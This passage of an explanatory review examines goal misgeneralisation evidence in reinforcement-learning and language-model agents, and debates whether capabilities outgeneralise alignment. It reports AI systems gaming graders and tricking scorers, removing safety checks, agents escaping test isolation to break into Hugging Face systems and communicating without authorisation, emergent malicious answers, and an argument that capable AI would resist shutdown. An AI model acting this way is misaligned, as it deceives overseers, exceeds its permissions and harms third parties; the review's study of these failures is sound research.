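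The 2025 paper concludes that agents can be mesa-optimisers and that this network is an example. It compares the numbers in the path channels to a learned measure of value, and points out that this measure differs from the training reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a route with ten extra steps earned 1 less. The path channels contain no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the pieces of a short path meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

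Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The network develops competing paths and selects between them, but the definition also requires an explicit objective. In the network, the same numbers represent both a path and how good it is, so there is no separate score that an engineer could rewrite to make it push boxes somewhere else.

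These studies are therefore strong evidence that training can produce planning, but they are not evidence of planning towards a wrong goal. The network planned to put boxes on targets, as its designers intended, and its mistaken measure of distance did little harm.

### Has anyone found the goal?

The agent trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, so it is a better candidate for having learned a wrong goal. Mini and colleagues could often redirect it by editing one of the 11 channels that track the cheese.

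To check what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from other mazes. At the point where the routes separated, this changed the agent's preferred move in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was not. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

The control was also incomplete. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the researchers averaged the agent's probabilities of making each move on the way to a chosen square, using the geometric mean. This average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The agent was harder to steer towards squares far from its usual route to the corner.

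Mini and colleagues describe the agent's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable, but an edit can redirect an agent without changing its goal. If someone moves a restaurant's pin on a map, a hungry driver will go to the wrong street but still want dinner. The edits to the cheese channels look similar. They made the network act as if the cheese were in a different place, but did not change whatever makes it go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

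Another of their experiments came closer to changing the preference. They recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted this difference while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. But adding the difference did not make it more likely to, and subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. One would expect an edit that controlled the strength of a goal to work both ways.

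There is also no evidence that the maze agent plans. The Sokoban studies found a plan that served the intended goal, and the maze study found traces of a goal's object. None of these studies examined a network that had learned both to plan and to pursue the wrong goal.

In 2026, Arghal and colleagues looked for plans as well as maps in the language model they used as a maze agent. A probe predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were right according to its decoded internal map, so many of its errors probably came from a faulty picture of the maze.

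The researchers had less success editing the model's map than reading it. They tried to make the model act as if it or its goal were on a different square. Changing the activity in one layer, at the points where their probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited all the layers at once at certain places in the text. They therefore leave open whether the representations they found cause the agent's behaviour. Even a successful edit of this kind would have moved the goal square on the agent's map without changing what kind of goal it pursues.

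The ten hidden numbers in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describe what its maze agents prefer, rather than where things are. But Brown and Young calculated these numbers by simulating each agent's training, with shared settings fitted to the agents' choices. They did not look for the numbers inside the networks, and a short description of an agent's preferences can predict its behaviour well even if no part of the network corresponds to it.

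These studies have found plans, maps, the positions of goal objects and part of a model of the world, often mixed together in the same channels. They have not isolated a goal as a separate part of a network that learned its behaviour without a built-in planner. In an agent like PlaNet, the designers made the reward model separate, so they could replace it without changing the rest. Even so, Ngo and colleagues note that it is unclear what PlaNet's learned models represent.

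## Does this failure occur in language-model agents?

Language models can keep their skills while pursuing the wrong goal. The clearest evidence is a 2026 experiment in which researchers rewarded models for correct answers to maths questions, but always put the correct answer at option A. Several models kept choosing A after the researchers moved the correct answers, often even though their written reasoning had reached the right number. Cases from more ordinary training and use are harder to classify.

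We can classify each case by asking whether the training feedback was correct, whether the model remained competent, and whether a particular wrong goal explains its behaviour better than error or imitation does. These questions are fairly easy to answer for the CoinRun agent, which had one reward function and one period of training. They are harder to answer for a language model, which first learns to predict a large amount of text, then usually learns from sample answers, and then from rewards that people or computer programs give to its own answers. A wrong goal could come from any of these stages, and the rewards may themselves be flawed. Users and companies then set further goals in written instructions. The model has also learned to imitate many kinds of writer, so it may write what a villain would say without having the same goals.

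Many of the experiments test single answers instead of long series of actions, so they reveal more about language models in general than about agents.

### "What's 6?"

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an early example in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave Gopher a prompt with ten sample dialogues, without changing its parameters. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the value of each unknown letter in an expression such as j + o − 6, then gave the result. Every expression had exactly two unknowns.

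Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied.

The ten examples were correct, and Gopher could still add. It asked one or three questions when that was appropriate, so it had not just copied the pattern of asking two. The researchers describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, which fits their broad definition of a goal. Imitation explains the behaviour about as well, since the computer's first reply in all ten examples was a question.

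The same paper treats a case involving OpenAI's InstructGPT as uncertain. OpenAI trained this model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, an earlier model without this training, only continued the text with other questions, such as how to get away with murder.

InstructGPT's harmful advice could be goal misgeneralisation, because the model may have trained mostly on innocuous questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it is harmful" lead to the same answer. But OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred harmful advice. In that case the cause was incorrect feedback, not goal misgeneralisation. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some judges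 had preferred such answers and others had not.

### The answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) removed this uncertainty by controlling the feedback. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,266 of them to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning. The models earned one reward for choosing the correct option and another for using the right format.

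Some copies of each model were trained on questions with the correct answer in a random position, and others on the same questions with the correct answer always at A. The reward was accurate in both cases, but in the second, a model received the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A.

The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with correct answers in random positions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 67% after ordinary training. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, roughly what it would get by guessing. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 31% after this training, compared with 82% without it.

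The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, so the researchers could check whether a low score meant that a model had forgotten how to do maths. They checked whether the reasoning reached the right number, once with a program that extracted the final number and once by asking another language model to judge. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which a model's reasoning reached the right answer but the model then chose a wrong option.

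| Model | Program, trained with random positions | Program, trained with answer at A | Judge, trained with random positions | Judge, trained with answer at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

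The two methods give very different rates, so the exact values are uncertain, but both rates rose sharply for the first three models. In one answer, the model's reasoning explicitly ruled out option A, but the model still chose it. The larger Qwen models had the same training but mostly kept choosing the right answers.

The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. The model also had to choose between a harmful option and honest work, 50 times in each order. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Although this test used only one question, the result shows that the model preferred the position and not the harm.

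Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with the answers in random positions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model almost entirely stopped choosing wrong answers after reasoning correctly. This quick recovery suggests that it had kept the skill, as *Goal Misgeneralization* requires. But two of the 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

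The experiment fits Langosco and colleagues' definition less well, because "answer A" is about as simple as a fixed rule can be.

### Alice and Bob

Training may have changed which option these models chose without much effect on their ability to find the right one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which they could observe a similar change. They suggest that a model may contain several ways of behaving, and that training may only change how often it uses each.

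The researchers first trained Gemma 3, a small Google model, on sample answers that two invented characters, Alice and Bob, gave to multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared sometimes with the label "Distribution: A" and sometimes with "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses to answer under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

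The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were identical.

A little mathematics shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability that the model answers as character i, and rᵢ the average reward that this character earns in training. The model's average reward is then J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Suppose each probability depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(ηᵢ). Training that follows the steepest increase in J changes these numbers at the rate

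dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

If Alice is right 60% of the time under label A and Bob always refuses, J starts at 0.3. Alice's number rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice's behaviour under label B never enters the calculation.

In another version, the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one. This requires working out the correct answer, so the wrong answers show that the model still has the skill. Training on one label again made the model worse on the other.

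The researchers introduced the bad behaviour in an earlier stage of training, and the feedback in the last stage was correct. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like their example. But the example shows why correct feedback in the last stage is not enough to classify a failure. A company that adapts somebody else's model may give it perfect feedback and still strengthen a behaviour the company does not know the model has.

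### Bad advice that spreads

Training can also bring out a character that nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect at OpenAI in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

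In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked them eight open-ended questions many times. Another language model graded the answers. Depending on the model and the subject, between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned but coherent, and between 4% and 18% were incoherent. Models trained on good advice gave hardly any misaligned answers and fewer incoherent ones. The harmful training therefore did some damage to competence, but the models mostly kept their ability to write sensible answers.

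Goal misgeneralisation requires correct feedback, which emergent misalignment lacks because the sample answers or rewards favoured bad advice from the start. Researchers were surprised by how broadly models generalised from this training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment alongside goal misgeneralisation under the broader heading of "unintended misgeneralization".

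A single wrong goal also probably doesn't explain the misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features, and found a feature that seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Some models that wrote out their reasoning also mentioned taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy".

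Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one of them in a model trained on good advice led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than any of the harmful training did. But in another model, three features led to different kinds of misalignment: megalomaniac boasts, rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

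The results fit a shift towards a kind of character the model had already learned about from text better than they fit a single goal, which would probably have produced more uniform results. That character may well have goals, and an agent that played a villain for long enough could do real harm. But separate answers to separate questions can't show whether the model would pursue a goal over many steps.

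### Rewards that teach cheating

Companies often train language models on programming tasks, using automatic tests to check whether the code works. A model that earns its reward by altering the tests is gaming its specification. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model would also misbehave in other settings.

One study examined a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family whose grader, the program that awarded its reward, did not detect altered tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the study's main test of emergent misalignment, but the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that conflicted with its task.

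The researchers describe these as signs that the cheating had generalised into other undesirable behaviour. If so, the model was trained on a flawed reward and also generalised too broadly from what it learned. Vetter and colleagues cite several later studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, in which reinforcement learning with flawed or even seemingly harmless rewards did produce emergent misalignment.

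Flawed rewards may also have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on the tests as a primary cause. The company found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating.

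Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they believed, wrongly, that the grader would also check how they had found it. The goal of getting the grader to accept the answer therefore explains their behaviour better than the goal of finding the answer. In a post with the same title as the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, describes efforts lasting several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

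The agents were competent and pursued something OpenAI did not want. But since training had rewarded cheating, the incident looks more like specification gaming than goal misgeneralisation. The agents' unauthorised communication with one another may be an exception, because OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

### Goals set by instructions

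A language-model agent usually gets its immediate goal from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from a developer. Over a long task, the agent may gradually stop following these instructions, which researchers call goal drift.

In a 2025 technical report, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt might tell an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then came under pressure from emails and news articles to make more profit, though none directly told it to change its goal. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then switch back to reducing emissions without a reminder.

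All four models drifted from their goals to some degree. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Agents drifted away from profit as well as towards it, so a hidden preference for profit can't explain all the results.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the first phase of the task with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text was not the main cause. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, and the agents drifted more when there were more nonsense replies. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

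Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulated fund. Over 30 steps of pressure, none drifted noticeably from the goal of maximising profit. But several carried on drifting when the researchers had them continue a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

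Some models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it, putting new money into profitable shares without selling the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had recovered completely in other tests. Unclear instructions explained some of the failure, since GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve that goal.

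Imitation explains inherited drift better than a new goal does, because the models drifted after reading a record of another agent drifting. The drift could still be goal misgeneralisation if training feedback had consistently favoured following the system prompt and the models had instead learned to continue the pattern in their context, but neither study examined how the models were trained.

### A lesson that faded

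Goals can also fail to generalise without a wrong goal replacing them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems makes it behave well. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training on tasks. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose good actions, and another on the same number about AI systems that chose bad ones. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then trained on reasoning tasks such as maths and programming, with no safety training.

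The copies were about equally capable afterwards. On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

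The models' skills therefore carried over to situations where the training on behaviour had little effect. Early training had a weaker effect here than in the maze agents, which kept their first goals through later training. This result also contrasts with emergent misalignment, where training on a few thousand bad answers changed a model's behaviour widely. The form of the training may partly explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

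### A verdict on each case

| Case | Was the feedback correct? | Did competence survive? | Does a particular wrong goal explain it best? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher asks "What's 6?" | Yes | Yes | Imitation fits about as well | Mild goal misgeneralisation, on a broad definition |
| InstructGPT advises on theft | Unknown | Yes | Possibly | Undecided |
| Answer always at A | Yes | Yes, in several models | Yes: choose A | Goal misgeneralisation, unless a fixed rule cannot count as a goal |
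| Alice and Bob | Only in the last stage | Yes | A built-in character explains it | Artificial demonstration |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Mostly | A character fits better | Related failure |
| Cheating on programming tests | No | Yes | Not clear beyond the tests | Specification gaming with wider effects |
| Hugging Face incident | Partly flawed | Yes | Yes: satisfy the grader | Mainly specification gaming |
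| Goal drift | Unknown | Mostly | Imitation fits better | Probably a different failure |
| Alignment midtraining | Documents, not feedback | Yes | No | Weak generalisation of the intended lesson |

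## As systems become more capable, which failure becomes more common?

The evidence does not yet show which failure becomes more common. More capable systems make fewer mistakes on any given task, but people then give them longer and harder tasks. In the most direct experiments so far, published in 2026, language models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned, which looks more like lost competence than pursuit of a wrong goal. But those experiments included few situations where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour, so they can't show how often a capable agent will pursue the proxy.

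The answer also depends on whether "more common" refers to the number of failures or their share. Suppose the delivery robot breaks down in 40 of 100 unfamiliar buildings and goes to the red door in 5. An improved version breaks down in only 10. If it still goes to the red door in 5, the number of red-door failures is the same, but their share of all failures has risen from 11% to 33%. The number could also rise, because some of the 30 buildings where the robot no longer breaks down may have a red door in the wrong place, which the improved robot can now reach.

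### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI systems at some point to start working very well in areas far beyond their training, while their good behaviour fails to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His argument has four main premises:

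1. Some AI system will eventually master subjects such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its most skilled feats.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so improving systems tend towards the same general skills.
3. Nothing comparable pulls a system's objective towards the one its developers prefer.
4. A capable system has reasons to resist some of the limits its developers trained into it, because it can't achieve its objective if they shut it down.

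Soares describes general skill as an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. The objective is a "free parameter", meaning it can vary without making the system less skilled.

He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. It learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities improve rapidly outside its training. Its training to accept shutdown stops working, while its training not to deceive itself still works because accurate beliefs help with almost any objective.

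Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, gave a reason for this difference in a 2022 essay quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects whatever produced them. A wrong goal that fits all the training cases causes no such error, so training does not correct it.

The same difference can persist after training if an agent keeps learning. If the delivery robot's map shows a corridor where there is a wall, the robot will hit the wall and can correct its map. But if the robot values the red door, it will arrive there as it predicted, and nothing about the trip will prompt it to look for a desk.

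Premise 3 is the easiest to challenge, because developers can correct a system's goal where the world does not. Koch and colleagues partly did this by moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels. Soares therefore needs a stronger claim, that developers will fail to prepare a system for the situations its new abilities make possible. This is plausible for a system that can do things nobody has thought of, but it is a prediction, and Soares says he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it.

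Premise 4 assumes that skill at thinking comes with a tendency to pursue goals coherently. A commenter on Soares's post asked why AI could not become superhuman at science well before it began to avoid shutdown. As an analogy, the commenter pointed out that matter and energy are equivalent, but harnessing huge amounts of energy in the industrial revolution did not let people create matter in similar quantities.

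The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects such results to improve before the sharp left turn. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass some threshold of capability without the turn happening. But he can't specify that threshold, and he admits people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late.

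### Why human abilities took off

Soares supports premise 1 with the example of humans, whose machines fly faster, fly higher and carry more than any other animal can. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities grew suddenly but attributes this to a cause that AI training lacks.

Quintin Pope's explanation is culture. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, but humans began to pass on much more of their learning. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one per generation. If even one part in 10,000 of this learning survives through culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

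In Pope's account, the jump was so large because evolution had wasted almost all of this learning. AI developers spend most of their computing power adjusting one large network directly, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and then deleting them, so there is no comparable wasted learning for an AI to start using.

Pope still thinks that AI could improve very quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expects most alignment methods to keep working after such improvements. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent capability advances, and predicts that none of the advances would make any of the methods useless. A more efficient way to train a large model, for example, shouldn't prevent developers from training it on human feedback. He suggests testing this by picking one item at random from each list and measuring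 how much they interfere with each other. He is more worried about AI that refines its own data, because data affects a model's values more than the design of its network does.

Pope's argument depends on an uncertain explanation of why human abilities took off. Many other animals learn by imitating their parents, so the ability to pass on learning did not begin with humans. Language or some other innovation may have made it suddenly more valuable, and an AI system could conceivably make a similar discovery.

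Even if Pope is right about humans, he has removed one reason to expect a sharp left turn without showing that there won't be one. His test of interference also addresses a narrower question than Soares's, because a training method may work equally well on a larger model and still leave it with a goal that fails in situations the training didn't include.

### Is judging easier than doing?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) predicts the opposite of what Soares does. Developers commonly train language models by training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then using its scores to train the policy. A paper on this method had remarked in passing that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. Millidge thinks this is because judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about.

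He offers five reasons:

- A reward model is often just a small addition to a large network, and language models can judge ethical questions about as well as people do.
- An agent can treat outcomes it is unsure about as bad and usually do fine, but it can't achieve much without handling uncertainty well.
- In mathematics and computing, it is generally easier to check a solution, such as a proof, than to find one.
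- People find it much easier to criticise the state of the world than to improve it.
- Young children know what they want long before they are able to get it.

Byrnes illustrates this view by noting that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. If people can teach an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

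Some of these reasons are less reassuring when an agent has the wrong goal. The delivery robot could treat everything unfamiliar as bad and still go to the stairwell, because the red door is the most familiar thing in the building. Checking a proof is easy because its rules are explicit, but judging a long plan may require the difficult skill of predicting its consequences. A judge can also generalise badly, as CoinRun's critic did.

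The largest gap in Millidge's argument is the step from knowing what people want to acting on it. Several of the models trained on data where the correct answer was always option A could work out the right answer but did not act on it. Millidge acknowledges part of this problem, saying he does not fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without planning, and that a policy may find and exploit flaws in a weaker reward model.

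When a critic raised the same objection to an argument of Pope's, Pope replied that he and his co-author meant more than that a network would know human values. They also meant that it could easily learn these values and connect them to its decisions. If so, inductive bias would favour the intended goal. Whether it does is an empirical question, since rival goals such as "do what the person giving feedback will approve of" may be just as easy to learn and may fit the training as well or better.

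### When an agent creates its own new situations

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. He divides progress in any field into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper can do all three and come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do the same in every field would keep discovering options that did not exist when people trained it.

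A more capable agent would get into unfamiliar situations, like the agent that learned to chop trees so well that it destroyed its forest. Byrnes expects its skills to survive because it keeps getting feedback on whether its ideas are true and its plans work, but it gets no such feedback on whether an outcome is good.

People who review each discovery can give feedback on the new options it creates, but if an AI works alone through many rounds of discovery, its original motivation has to cover options that nobody foresaw. Byrnes thinks that an AI motivated to solve a particular technical problem could simply use its new ideas to solve it, as an optimist might expect, but he worries that it might also find new ways to satisfy its motivation that nobody wanted. He leans towards pessimism and says the outcome depends on how developers build the system.

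In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not yet do all three steps to any significant degree, but he warned that this might soon be out of date. His argument therefore now depends less on whether AI can make discoveries and more on how much people supervise them.

### Measuring how consistently models fail

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made part of this dispute measurable by asking whether a model that gets something wrong does so in the same way each time. Consistent errors might reflect pursuit of a wrong goal, while inconsistent ones suggest that the model isn't reliably pursuing anything.

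In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. In every category, higher rankings for intelligence went with lower rankings for coherence.

The survey results may depend more on how respondents understood the word "coherent" than on intelligence. A person with a job, a family and three hobbies has more goals than a thermostat, but may pursue each well. One commenter in the later debate agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable.

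For the experiments, the researchers used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

If a model's outputs are numbers, the bias is the difference between their average and the target. The variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own average, and the error is their average squared distance from the target. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

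error-incoherence = variance / error

In these invented examples, the target is always 0.

| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

If the correct output is 0, a model that always outputs 3 makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that alternates equally between 3 and −3 has an error-incoherence of 1, because its errors average to zero. A model that alternates equally between 0.1 and −0.1 also scores 1, although its mean squared error is 900 times smaller.

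To measure a model on a set of questions, the researchers added up the variance for all the questions and divided the sum by the total error, so questions with large errors count for more.

The usual way to estimate bias and variance is to train many copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced the squared distances with KL divergences between sets of probabilities:

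average error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y gives the correct option a probability of 1, f is the model's prediction on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over all its attempts. KL(y ‖ f̄) replaces bias², and the average of KL(f̄ ‖ f) replaces variance.

The exact score depends on the formula. With the researchers' settings, a model that confidently picked one of four options at random would score about 0.93. Using squared differences between the probabilities, it would score 0.5, because its average prediction would still be far from the correct answer. The researchers found similar trends with both methods, so comparisons between scores are more informative than any single score.

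### The models and their tasks

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which let them compare models of different sizes with the same design. They did this work in the summer of 2025, so developers have since released much more capable models. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of advanced science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
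- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the result
- questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected or having its objectives changed

They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. For GPQA and MMLU, they gave the model ten different sets of example questions and took three answers with each. For SWE-bench, they recorded which automatic tests each repair passed, to see whether an agent failed the same tests every time.

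Some of the safety questions had no single correct answer. For these, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. This measures variance but not bias, so it can't show what share of the answers' faults was consistent.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

On every task, the models made less consistent errors on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. At a given length of reasoning, the Qwen3 models' errors were almost equally inconsistent whatever the model's size, although the larger models made fewer errors.

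The researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably less consistent in the group with more reasoning. Models reasoning for longer about harder questions can't explain this difference, because both groups contain answers to the same questions.

It still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, short arguments may make only one or two options look plausible, while longer arguments can be found for all of them. Some attempts may also have started with more uncertainty about the answer, which led the model both to reason for longer and to answer more erratically.

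Another result suggests that long reasoning does not in itself make errors inconsistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, the models became more accurate, and all except Sonnet 4 became slightly more consistent in their errors. The researchers suggest that a larger budget may help a model to backtrack and correct its mistakes.

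### Mixed results with larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy.

Error-incoherence can rise even as models become more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2, and a larger one has 0.1 for each. The larger model has half the variance, and its total error is 0.2 instead of 0.8. But its error-incoherence is 0.5, twice the small model's 0.25, because its squared bias is only one sixth as large.

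RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's summary emphasised the wrong results. The summary says that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, became more consistent in four of five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent in the hardest group. The first version of RobertM's critique overstated the opposite case, and a commenter's objections prompted a correction. On this evidence, a larger model's errors may be more or less consistent, depending on the task.

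### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

The researchers also built a small test of whether a network learns what to aim for before it learns to pursue that aim reliably. They wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical bowl by repeatedly taking a step downhill. The height of the bowl at a point x is

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A is a table of numbers that sets the bowl's shape. The bowl was 50 times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend.

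They trained networks of different sizes to predict the program's next step from its current position. Then they let each network take its own steps, so any mistake affected where it went next. They measured bias and variance relative to the lowest point.

Error-incoherence rose in every network as the network took more steps. It levelled off sooner in the smaller networks because they lost the path and got stuck, which made their failures more alike. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions.

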